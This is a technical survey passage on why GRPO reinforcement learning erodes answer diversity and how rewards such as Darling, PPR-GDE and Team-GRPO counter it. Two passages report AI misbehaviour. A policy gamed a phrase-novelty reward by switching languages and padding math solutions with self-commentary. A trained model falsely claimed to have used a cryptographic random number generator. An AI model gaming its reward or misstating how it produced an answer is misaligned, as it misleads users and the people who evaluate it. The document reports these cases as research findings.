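A verifier gives two correct answers the same reward, so the right-hand side is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays constant on average. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) derives this result for GRPO and concludes that variety among correct answers disappears only by chance. Each step trains on a finite sample, so one of two equally good solutions may happen to come up more often. It then becomes more common, and the reward does not correct the imbalance. Population geneticists call the same process drift.

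Their simulation shows how slow drift can be. It has 12 possible answers to one prompt. Eight are correct, and these fall into three groups representing different strategies. The policy counts as collapsed once a single answer holds at least 75% of the probability and its strategy holds at least 90%. The median run collapsed after about 4,700 steps with 16 samples per step, while no run collapsed within 5,000 steps with 64 samples.

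Each prompt comes up only a few times in real training, so drift on single prompts is probably too slow to explain much of the loss of diversity, although answers to different prompts may drift together because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The neutral result also applies only to answers that are always correct. If an algebraic approach to a problem succeeds 90% of the time and a geometric one 60%, the algebraic approach has the higher average reward, so training with a verifier favors it.

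With a learned reward model, the policy loses diversity through selection rather than drift. Two styles almost never have exactly the same average score, so the probability of the higher-scoring style keeps growing relative to the other. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{0.1t}$. The higher-scoring style eventually takes over, even if the gap is small and people like both styles equally.

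The KL penalty can stop the takeover, but only if its coefficient is large enough. Suppose an early word decides which of two styles an answer follows, and the reference model picks each style half the time. The reward model scores the first style 0.1 higher and sees no other difference. With centred advantages and groups of eight, the token weights given in the first section balance when

$$\frac{7}{8}\cdot 0.1 = \beta\left(\frac{1}{2(1-w)} - \frac{1}{2w}\right),$$

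where $w$ is the share of the first style. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the second style keeps about 18% of the answers. At 0.001, the value in R1's first GRPO stage and in many of the experiments described so far, it keeps about 0.6%.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because a lone answer in the second style in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it scores 0.1 or 0.001 lower than the others. The second style's share falls below 1% at the larger coefficient and to about 0.02% at the smaller one.

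### Why an entropy bonus is a blunt remedy

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more answers, counters both drift and selection. But it rewards every unlikely answer, including the bad ones. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the bonus has weight $\varepsilon$, training converges to a policy in which each wrong answer is $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$ times as likely as each correct one. This ratio is negligible at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but 13.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and most prompts have far more possible wrong answers than right ones.

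One proposed remedy reduces the reward for each correct answer in proportion to the share of the policy's output that uses the same strategy. Wrong answers are exempt, so the policy has no incentive to find new ways of being wrong. In the 12-answer simulation, a broad range of settings preserved all three strategies and left almost no wrong answers. The penalty must stay smaller than the reward for being correct, or wrong answers become competitive with correct ones again.

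This remedy needs a verifier to determine which answers can earn a diversity reward. A preference reward model doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so a trainer who uses one needs another way to avoid rewarding answers that are merely odd.

### Counting different answers

The counts of distinct answers given earlier come from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that allow many reasonable responses. The model answers each prompt ten times, and a classifier groups answers that have the same meaning. The score is the average number of groups per prompt, from 1 (all ten answers mean the same thing) to 10 (all ten differ).

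The classifier was trained on human judgments of whether two answers were equivalent. It matched those judgments on 79% of 100 held-out pairs, more often than GPT-4o or o1-mini did when Li and colleagues tested them on the same task. With an error rate of about one in five, the absolute counts are rough, but the errors should affect different models similarly unless one of them has learned to exploit the classifier.

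Measures of word variety can miss most of the loss of diversity. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, the number of distinct answers fell by more than half, but the share of distinct four-word sequences in the answers fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

### Darling

Li and colleagues designed Darling (short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), published in September 2025, to reward variety in meaning directly. A small classifier compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning:

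$$D_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big(y_i \text{ and } y_j \text{ differ in meaning}\big), \qquad r_i^{\text{Darling}} = r_i\,D_i.$$

In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all three of the others, so their diversity is 1.

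The classifier follows NoveltyBench's design and learned from the same human judgments, but it can read much longer answers. It was 78% accurate on the held-out pairs. Li and colleagues chose a small classifier because asking a large language model to compare every pair would take too much computation during training.

Quality and diversity are multiplied because they have different scales, and in a plain sum the one that varies more would dominate. GDPO was designed to solve this problem. Multiplication also means that an answer with a score near zero gains almost nothing by being unusual, so it partly substitutes for a verifier's gate.

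However, the diversity factor can outweigh a large difference in quality. If six answers in a group of eight have the same meaning, each has a diversity of 2/7. One of them with a quality score of 3 then gets a reward of 0.86, which is less than the reward of 1 for a unique answer that scores 1.

The product is also unreliable with preference reward models, because their scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Suppose a common answer scores 2.2 with a diversity of 0.5, and a unique one scores 2.0 with a diversity of 1. The products are 1.1 and 2.0, so the unique answer gets the higher reward. If the reward model's offset for this prompt were 4 points lower, the scores would be −1.8 and −2.0, the products would be −0.9 and −2.0, and the common answer would get the higher reward. Subtracting the group mean afterwards doesn't fix this, because the multiplication comes first. The definition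 of the reward doesn't guard against the problem, so a developer who adopts it should check that the reward model's scores are positive.

### What Darling achieved on chat and writing

The main experiments used the same WildChat setup as Li and colleagues' test of dividing advantages by the standard deviation, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Ten passes through the 10,000 prompts took about 3,100 steps for the 8-billion-parameter policy, far more than the few hundred to which DeepSeek limited R1's training with preference rewards. Darling only centres the advantages, while the GRPO baseline also divides them by the standard deviation.

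The table includes two rival methods. DivPO is a form of DPO that trains the policy to prefer the most unusual good answer over the most ordinary poor one. GRPO-Unlikeliness raises the reward for answers that the policy was unlikely to write. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing on EQ-Bench, and the table reports those results as Elo ratings.

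| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | ArenaHard, creative writing | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 54.4 | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6 | 59.5 | 724 | 3.53 |
| Darling | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.6 | 17.7 | 737 | 2.95 |
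| GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 1261 | 2.31 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5 | 84.2 | 1346 | 3.15 |
| Darling | 80.4 | 91.2 | 1531 | 4.26 |

Darling scores best in every column at both model sizes, and both models end with more varied outputs than they started with. Raising the sampling temperature does not have the same effect. Li and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and found that the Darling models combined quality and variety better than the starting models or the GRPO models.

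The gain in variety is better established than the gain in quality, because part of the quality gain comes from dropping the division. Darling's lead over the 8-billion-parameter GRPO run without division shrinks to 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on creative writing, both within the uncertainty of the tests. Its lead in distinct answers stays large, at 5.49 to 2.28. On ArenaHard's difficult prompts, mostly mathematics and code, Darling scored 31.1% and standard GRPO 33.9%, a difference also within the error.

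The measure of variety isn't independent of training either, because the classifier in the reward and the one in NoveltyBench were trained on the same human judgments. They probably share some mistakes, so a policy that exploits errors in the first may also score well on the second without giving more varied answers. The paper's examples give some reason for concern. One prompt asks for a single shop to buy a wallet from and says that the user doesn't need the reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" four times. After Darling training it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, but it defended each choice at length. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ, but they are the same answer for someone who wanted only a name.

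Another prompt asks for a number between 1 and 100. The untrained model picked 53 every time, and the trained one picked 53, 73, 67 and 53. In three of those four answers, the trained model claimed the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which it almost certainly didn't use. The examples include no answers from the plain GRPO policy, so the reward model, the diversity reward or both could have led to these claims.

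### Adding, multiplying and counting phrases

Li and colleagues compared their method of multiplying quality by diversity with adding the two, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Before adding, they scaled the quality scores and the diversity values to each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They also tried multiplying quality by a simpler diversity measure, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group.

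| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | ArenaHard, creative writing | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality + diversity | 53.2 | 60.8 | 69.2 | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity (Darling) | 55.2 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 5.49 |
| Quality × new phrases | 53.8 | 66.5 | 71.9 | 3.59 |

The sum did almost as well as the product and was clearly worse only on the uncorrected win rate, which favours long answers. Li and colleagues prefer the product because it needs no rescaling and no weight to tune. A developer whose reward model often gives negative scores would have reason to prefer the sum, since rescaling removes the offset.

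Rewarding new phrases did as well as Darling with the judges but preserved much less variety of meaning. A policy can easily earn that reward by saying the same thing in new words.

On mathematics, where a verifier supplied the quality score, the policy exploited the phrase reward. It sometimes switched to another language, and sometimes finished the solution and then commented on its own performance. In the paper's example, the text after the final answer discusses which step felt uncertain, lists similar problems and estimates how hard the question was. This extra text is full of phrases that no other solution contains, and it doesn't reduce the reward for correctness because the verifier checks only the final answer.

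The phrase reward lowered the average chance that a single attempt was correct to 22.5%, from 23.4% with plain GRPO, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The problem is how the reward defines variety, and the same could happen with a classifier of meaning if the policy found text that the classifier wrongly labels as new.

### Can variety improve quality?

The mathematics experiments give the best evidence that it can, because a program judged the answers and dividing by the standard deviation made no difference there. For these experiments, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognize whether two solutions use different strategies. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, supplied the labels, and the classifier agreed with it on 89% of 200 held-out pairs. Multiplying the verifier's score of 0 or 1 by diversity gives wrong solutions no reward and gives correct solutions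 a larger reward when few others in the group resemble them.

The table gives the chance that one attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, averaged over four sets of competition problems.

| | One attempt | At least one of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Darling | 26.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 32.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Darling | 36.1 | 70.2 |

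(The paper's text gives a one-attempt gain of 1.9 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, but its detailed results average to the 3.9 shown here.) Before training, the smaller model solved roughly 15% of problems in one attempt and 50% within 128. GRPO therefore made the model much more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but hardly widened the range of problems it could solve. Darling widened that range as well. The largest gains in the 128-attempt measure came on the hardest of the four problem sets, though three of them have only 30 problems each.

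Li and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration. GRPO can reinforce a better answer only if the group contains one, and a group of eight nearly identical solutions seldom does. A diversity reward keeps unusual attempts in the sample for longer, and some of them are correct.

With a preference reward model, the diversity factor may also limit overoptimization, because a habit that the reward model overrates earns less reward once it makes the answers alike. The factor might penalize stock openings and recurring plots, such as those in Baldo and colleagues' runs, but it would miss padding that differs from answer to answer. The experiments don't separate this effect from exploration.

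The judges on the chat benchmarks can't settle whether users benefit from more varied answers. GPT-4o compares one answer at a time with a stored one, so its verdicts can show that variety did little harm to answer quality, but they don't measure whether the model would write the same thing to everyone. GPT-4o may also share the reward model's biases, and no people rated the trained models. The results from EQ-Bench's second judge are consistent with GPT-4o's, with Darling's stories scoring best on originality and avoiding cliché, but that judge is also a language model.

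### Variety in role-playing

PPR-GDE, from *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (May 2026), adds a variety term to a pairwise reward instead of multiplying the two. The pairwise reward comes from the two-order comparisons described earlier. An answer that wins both comparisons earns a fixed reward, reduced if it is longer than the shortest winner, and the loser gets the negative of that reward. If the two verdicts disagree, the trainer leaves both answers out of the update.

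The diversity part works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an answer's meaning. Let $d_i$ be the distance between answer $i$'s embedding and the average embedding of its subgroup. The reward is then

$$R_i^{\text{div}} = \frac{d_i - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}, \qquad s_i = R_i^{\text{pair}} + \lambda R_i^{\text{div}},$$

so the most unusual answer gets 1 and the most typical 0. If $d_{\max}-d_{\min}$ is below a threshold, every answer in the subgroup gets 0, which keeps the formula from enlarging trivial differences. The trainer then normalizes the total $s_i$ as in standard GRPO, including the division.

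The experiments used three small Qwen models, trained on 11,895 examples of playing a character and answering questions in that character's voice. The table gives two quality scores and how many clusters a model's answers to the same prompt form when grouped by meaning.

| | Style of the character | General response quality | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| 3B, GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
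| 3B, PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| 1.5B before | 3.21 | 3.00 | 4.08 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 4.81 | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| 1.5B, PPR-GDE | 4.94 | 2.82 | 3.02 |
| 0.6B before | 3.38 | 1.79 | 3.53 |
| 0.6B, GRPO | 4.80 | 2.99 | 1.39 |
| 0.6B, PPR-GDE | 4.97 | 2.25 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE produced 15% to 47% more clusters than GRPO on all three models, but every model produced fewer clusters after training than before. Pairwise comparison alone ($\lambda = 0$) didn't preserve diversity. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way ended with 1.84 clusters, slightly fewer than with ordinary GRPO.

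Raising $\lambda$ steadily increased the number of clusters, and above 0.8 the model had over 30% more than with GRPO. The style score stayed level, which the paper takes as a sign that variety does little harm. But the score was already about 4.9 or higher, apparently on a five-point scale, which left little room for differences between settings to show.

On the 3-billion-parameter model, general response quality was 2.81 without the diversity reward and 2.60 with it, which the paper acknowledges as a real trade-off. This result conflicts with the idea that variety improves quality, but the models were small, the scores come from one set of runs, and summing the rewards favors unusual answers whether or not they are good.

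Replacing the pairwise reward with ordinary scores while keeping the diversity reward gave 7.67 clusters and lowered the style score to 4.22. The paper concludes that diversity dominated the training signal. One likely reason is that small extra rewards, as described earlier, dominate when the main scores in a group are close together. The pairwise reward prevents this by keeping a fixed gap between winners and losers.

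### The same collapse in images

Image generators also lose diversity. Liu, Huang and colleagues group the images for each caption into clusters by visual similarity and add a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$ to each image's score, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ is the size of the image's cluster. With eight images, an image in a cluster of its own gets a bonus of 2.83 before weighting, and an image in a cluster of six gets 1.15. They also keep the policy close to the original model during the early steps of generation, when an image's overall structure forms.

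In three pairings of two image generators with two reward models, the average perceptual distance between images was 14% to 19% higher than with ordinary GRPO, and quality scores were equal or slightly better. Some of the gain comes from a penalty for moving away from the original model, which the baseline lacked, but an ablation found that the bonus added variety beyond the penalty's effect. The method also uses this distance to form its clusters, which could favor it on that measure, but three other measures of diversity improved too.

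A reward of this kind, like Darling's and PPR-GDE's, depends on the other answers in the group, which makes the group mean a biased baseline.

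## How the group baseline distorts diversity rewards

Subtracting the group mean does no harm when each answer's reward depends only on that answer, but diversity rewards also depend on the other answers in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, published in November 2026, proves that with such rewards GRPO optimizes a different objective, in which an answer loses credit for making the other answers more valuable.

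### Why the mean is usually harmless

As before, let $s_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$. Averaged over the policy's own samples, $s_i$ is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1. So if a number $b$ does not depend on answer $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,s_i] = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i] = 0,$$

and subtracting $b$ from the reward leaves the average update unchanged. *Le Critique* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for this at the level of tokens: the information behind the baseline must be independent of the current token, given the text so far.

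GRPO's mean includes $r_i$, but that only rescales the advantage, as the comparison with RLOO showed. The effective baseline is the mean of the other rewards. An ordinary reward model does not use answer $i$ when scoring the other answers, so the mean of their rewards is a valid baseline.

Suppose seven of eight jokes use the same pun and the eighth uses a different one. With Darling's diversity measure, the eighth joke scores 1. It also raises the diversity of each of the other seven from 0 to 1/7, since each now differs from one joke in the group. Their higher rewards raise the baseline that GRPO subtracts from the eighth joke's reward.

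### The identity

Let own$(y)$ be the reward that answer $y$ can expect for itself, and ext$(y)$ the total reward that the other $G-1$ answers can expect when $y$ is in their group. The paper defines a family of updates that differ only in a number $\alpha$:

$$g_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\,s(y)\big].$$

The gradient of the group's average reward is $g_1$. A policy gradient with no group baseline (REINFORCE) gives $g_0$. GRPO with centred advantages gives

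$$\alpha = -\frac{1}{G-1},$$

which is −1 for a group of two and −1/7 for a group of eight. These results hold up to positive constants that only change the step size, for any reward that treats the other answers in the group symmetrically.

The proof is short. The gradient of the group's total reward is the expected sum, over all answers $i$, of the total reward times $s_i$. Given answer $i$, the expected total is own plus ext, so $\alpha$ is 1. GRPO's advantage is proportional to

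$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j,$$

and given answer $i$, its expected value is own minus ext divided by $G-1$. With an ordinary reward, ext is the same number for every answer. It then drops out by the argument above, and all three updates agree.

The paper describes GRPO's version as a zero-sum tournament. Each answer's payoff is its own reward minus the average of the others', so an answer can gain by lowering the others' rewards. Larger groups bring $\alpha$ closer to 0, which moves GRPO towards having no baseline, but $\alpha$ never becomes positive, so no group size makes GRPO follow the gradient of the group's reward.

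### Two good answers

Suppose a group has two answers, each with quality $q = 0.8$, and the reward is $q(1+\lambda d)$ with $\lambda = 2$. The distance $d$ is 1 if the answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. Two different answers each get $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, while two copies of the same answer each get 0.8. The different answers get three times the reward, but in both cases each answer's reward equals the group mean, so GRPO gives it zero advantage.

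When the qualities differ, the first answer's advantage is

$$A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d).$$

Suppose a group has two answers, with qualities of 0.8 and 0.6. The better answer gets an advantage of +0.1 if the two mean the same thing and +0.3 if they differ. The weaker answer gets −0.1 or −0.3, so GRPO pushes it down three times as hard when its meaning is different. Raising the diversity weight $\lambda$ to 4 makes that five times as hard, so a developer who raised it in response to a loss of variety would make the loss worse.

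### How much of a diversity bonus survives

The simplest diversity reward adds a bonus to the quality score. The bonus is $\lambda$ times the answer's average distance from the others, and the distance is the same whichever of two answers one starts from. An answer's distinctness then counts once in its own reward and once more, spread over the group, in the others' rewards. The weight on the bonus is therefore $1+\alpha$. That is 2 in the true gradient and $(G-2)/(G-1)$ in GRPO, so the share that survives is

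$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}.$$

| Group size | $\alpha$ under GRPO | Surviving share of the bonus | Coefficient that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | None |
| 4 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 3 times as large |
| 8 | −1/7 | 3/7 | 7/3 times as large |
| 64 | −1/63 | 31/63 | About 2 times as large |

The share is always less than one half. For a group larger than two, a trainer can compensate exactly by multiplying $\lambda$ by the number in the last column. In a group of two, the share is zero, so no value of $\lambda$ can compensate. The share is smaller for bonuses that compare more than two answers at a time. If each comparison involves $m$ answers, the share is $(G-m)/(m(G-1))$, which is always less than $1/m$.

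Multiplying quality by diversity, as Darling does, creates a problem that no coefficient solves. When two answers differ, each earns a bonus in proportion to its own quality, so the better one earns more. It helps to split the bonus into two parts:

- a shared part, $\tfrac{1}{2}(q_1+q_2)\,d$, which both answers receive and which raises the group's total;
- a transfer, $\tfrac{1}{2}(q_1-q_2)\,d$, which the better answer gains and the weaker one loses.

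The transfer, meaning reward that one response gains at another's expense, cancels in the group's total, so the true gradient gives it weight 0 and gives the shared part weight 2. GRPO gives the shared part weight $(G-2)/(G-1)$ and the transfer weight $G/(G-1)$, which are 6/7 and 8/7 in a group of eight. Raising the diversity reward's coefficient scales both weights equally, so it doesn't remove the transfer.

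This distortion matters less in larger groups. The paper computed where each update would settle for small sets of possible answers, and compared the group's reward there with the best attainable. With graded quality and a continuous distance between answers, GRPO reached 0.3%, 61% and 70% of the optimum in groups of two, four and eight. With the best coefficient, it reached 11%, 89% and 96%. With a yes-or-no measure of difference like Darling's, the best coefficient nearly closed the gap in groups of four and eight. GRPO can therefore follow the wrong gradient and still end near the optimum, provided the groups are not tiny and the coefficient is tuned.

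### Win rates and shared rewards

Win rates within a group, which GPRS and *Pref-GRPO* use, also depend on the other answers, but this causes no distortion. The win rates in a group always add up to the same number, so when one answer gains, the others lose the same amount in total. Therefore ext equals a constant minus own, and the weight becomes $1-\alpha$. GRPO amplifies the win rate by $G/(G-1)$, a factor of 2 for a group of two and 8/7 for a group of eight, which changes only the step size.

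The true gradient of the group's average win rate is zero, because no policy can raise that average. A developer who uses win rates instead wants each answer to beat what the policy typically writes. This is the case $\alpha = 0$, where the tournament's update points in the same direction as the developer's aim.

When the reward is a win rate plus a symmetric diversity bonus, GRPO in a group of eight multiplies the win rate by 8/7 and the bonus by 6/7, compared with $\alpha = 0$. The bonus therefore has three quarters of its intended weight relative to the win rate. It has half its intended weight in a group of four and none in a group of two. Only the bonus needs correcting, because applying the true gradient to the win rate would erase the win rate's contribution.

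At the opposite extreme, the whole group shares one score, such as whether any answer is correct, and every advantage is zero. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, ran into this problem when training models to draw samples from a stated distribution. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, gave heads a probability of 0.678. When they scored each group as a whole by its closeness to the target, the model learned nothing under GRPO. They instead rewarded each answer by twice the difference between its target probability and its frequency among the other answers, and the probability of heads fell to 0.041.

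They also proved that subtracting the group mean from this reward adds a push of weight $1/G$ towards repeating the same outcomes, which agrees with the identity. With their groups of 64, this push shifts the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability).

### Team-GRPO

The remedy proposed in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* is an advantage whose average follows the true gradient. Let $R$ be the total reward of the group, and $R_{-i}$ the total after deleting answer $i$ and recomputing the rewards of the rest as if they were the whole group. Then

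$$A_i = R - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R_{-i}.$$

This is $G$ times the change that answer $i$ makes to the group's mean reward. The baseline $R_{-i}$ does not depend on answer $i$, so it reduces noise without biasing the update.

For rewards built from pairwise distances, Team-GRPO needs no extra calls to a reward model or classifier, because the trainer already has the distance table and only deletes a row and a column. A judge that scores the whole set would need $G$ extra calls per group. In a group of two, deleting one answer leaves the other with nothing to compare it to, so the method estimates the baseline from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch. In the paper's example, Team-GRPO's updates have 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of RLOO's at three group sizes from 4 to 16.

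The next table extends the earlier example to a group of four answers. Three have the same meaning and quality $q = 0.8$, and the fourth has a different meaning. The reward is again $q(1+2D)$, where $D$ is the share of the other answers that differ in meaning. Each entry is the fourth answer's advantage.

| Quality of the unusual answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, centred | +0.80 | −0.10 | −1.00 |
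| Credit for the answer's own reward only ($\alpha = 0$) | +1.60 | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Team-GRPO | +3.20 | +2.00 | +0.80 |

In the first column, all three rules favour the unusual answer. In the second, GRPO discourages an answer that is half as good as the others but adds variety.

In the last column, Team-GRPO makes a worthless answer more likely because its presence raises the diversity scores of the three good ones. The arithmetic is correct, but the reward is flawed. If a policy could write only one good answer and one worthless alternative, its average reward would be highest when it wrote the worthless one 25% of the time. GRPO's bias happens to guard against this, as does the middle row, for which the paper also gives an unbiased formula. This formula subtracts the average of the others' rewards, recomputed without answer $i$, and suits a developer who wants to credit an answer for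 being good and unusual but not for making the others look diverse.

### Tests on survey answers

The first test with a language model used a setting simple enough to check the theory exactly. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model chose among four options with qualities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and its reward was the option's quality plus a diversity bonus. In groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, even with a diversity weight of 5. Team-GRPO settled near the predicted optimum of 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%. In groups of four, GRPO gave the best option 88%, and tripling the diversity weight lowered this to 54%, which matches the table of surviving shares. The optimum gives 4% to an option of zero quality, a mild case of the danger just described.

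The second test used GlobalOpinionQA. The model answered each question as a randomly selected adult in a given country, and the goal was to match the distribution of answers in that country. The reward for each answer was twice the share of the country's respondents who gave it, minus the share of the other samples in its group that gave it. Training lasted 200 steps with 256 samples per step. The table shows the error on 510 unseen questions, measured as the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the real shares. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

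| | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, centred | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 0.131 | | |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

(Without a group baseline the expected update is the same at every group size, so one run covers all three.)

In groups of two, the penalty for repeating an answer cancels, and only the reward for popular answers remains. GRPO therefore learned to give the majority answer. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples agreed, and its answers were much further from human opinion than before training. Larger groups prevented this collapse, but their error was still more than twice that of Team-GRPO.

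The repetition penalty here is symmetric, so a larger coefficient would also have fixed GRPO in groups of four and eight. The Team-GRPO runs at those sizes effectively used one, since their formula is equivalent on average to RLOO with a larger repetition penalty. The result at $G=2$ is the stronger argument for a new method, because no coefficient helps there.

### Tests on open-ended prompts

The third test is closest to ordinary training with a preference reward model. The model trained for 150 steps on 4,000 WildChat prompts, without a KL penalty. The reward was $q(1+2D)$, where a Skywork reward model gave the quality $q$ and distances between embeddings gave the diversity $D$. The evaluation used 400 NoveltyBench prompts and averaged three runs. NoveltyBench's utility score adds up the quality of the answers that differ in meaning from earlier ones, with later answers counting for less.

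| | Utility | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, $G=2$ | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=2$ | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, $G=8$ | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=8$ | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO's utility is higher than GRPO's by 1.16 in groups of two (95% interval 0.52 to 1.80) and by 0.56 in groups of eight (0.32 to 0.81). Team-GRPO kept roughly the variety the model started with, while GRPO lost some at both group sizes. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model trained in groups of two gave 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

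Someone who reads only one answer would be slightly better off with GRPO, whose first answers scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher. GRPO also moved much further from the starting model. At equal KL divergence, Team-GRPO led in utility by 0.84 and 0.62.

The training reward model and the benchmark's scorer both come from the Skywork family. As a check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 grouped and scored answers to 100 of the prompts. Team-GRPO's lead in utility shrank to 0.61 and 0.26, but both intervals were still above zero. No people rated the answers.

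### Dividing by the standard deviation does not repair the bias

The tests above used centred advantages. In a group of two, a symmetric bonus adds the same amount to both rewards, so subtracting the group mean removes it, and dividing by the standard deviation can't restore it.

In larger groups the effect depends on the group size, as noted earlier. With the four options and a diversity weight of 1, where the optimum gives the best option 54%, the paper computed these shares for it:

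| | $G=3$ | $G=4$ | $G=6$ | $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 100% | 88% | 81% | 79% |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 100% | 69% | 81% | 71% |

Division helped at two group sizes here. Across six kinds of group-dependent reward, it changed GRPO's result by at most 9 percentage points and never closed a gap with Team-GRPO.

Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation made a larger difference to Darling. Li and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model gave 5.49 distinct answers out of ten when they only centred the advantages, but 3.35 when they also divided. Reward noise may explain the larger effect, since the paper's calculations assume exact rewards and Darling's quality scores come from a learned model.

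### How this fits with Darling's gains

Darling uses a group-dependent reward with the ordinary group mean, and it still beat GRPO on both quality and variety. This is consistent with the identity, which implies that a diversity reward loses much of its strength in groups of eight. Li and colleagues compared Darling with GRPO trained on quality alone, and even a weakened diversity reward is better than none.

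Darling's reward has no separate quality term to outweigh the diversity part, which probably also matters. Suppose a policy can write two different answers, with quality scores of 1 and 0.5. Training settles on the mix at which own plus $\alpha$ times ext is equal for the two answers. In groups of eight, GRPO gives the better answer 72% and the weaker one 28%, while Team-GRPO gives each 50%. The weaker answer disappears under GRPO only if its score is below a seventh of the better one's.

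This suggests that GRPO's bias is fairly mild for Darling at $G=8$ and favors quality. The bias may have helped on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which judge one answer at a time. With groups of two, training would eliminate the weaker answer entirely.

It remains odd that GRPO in groups of eight lost variety on NoveltyBench in the Team-GRPO experiments, while Darling gained some. Two likely reasons are the separate quality term and the measure of distance. In the groups-of-two runs with $\lambda = 2$, the average embedding distance within a group late in training was only 0.15 to 0.25, so the diversity factor was typically about 1.3 to 1.5 and varied little between answers. Darling uses a classifier that gives 0 or 1 for each pair and closely resembles the benchmark's own. Darling's runs also had a small KL penalty and a different starting model.

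### Independent evidence

Other researchers had already found the mathematical problem in special cases, which makes the identity easier to trust. Arabi and colleagues found it in distribution matching. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, found it in training that rewards the best of several answers. In that training, an answer's score depends on whether it beats the others, so even the mean of the other answers' scores depends on the answer being evaluated. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues recompute the others' scores without that answer, as Team-GRPO does.

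There is less evidence from training runs. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores subsets of a group and credits each answer with the scores of the subsets that contain it. This also follows the true gradient, but the group must be larger than the subsets. On the survey questions in the Team-GRPO paper, Poly-EPO did about as well as Team-GRPO with groups of four and eight. In the *Poly-EPO* paper's mathematics experiments, which used eight samples per problem, the number of different strategies among correct solutions rose steadily under Poly-EPO but stayed flat under GRPO with an added diversity bonus. The two methods also combined correctness and diversity differently, so the baseline may not explain the whole gap.

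*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits each answer with the diversity the group would lose without it, as Team-GRPO does. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 47.2% to 52.8%. The GRPO baseline had no diversity reward, so the gain could come from rewarding diversity at all rather than from this way of assigning credit.

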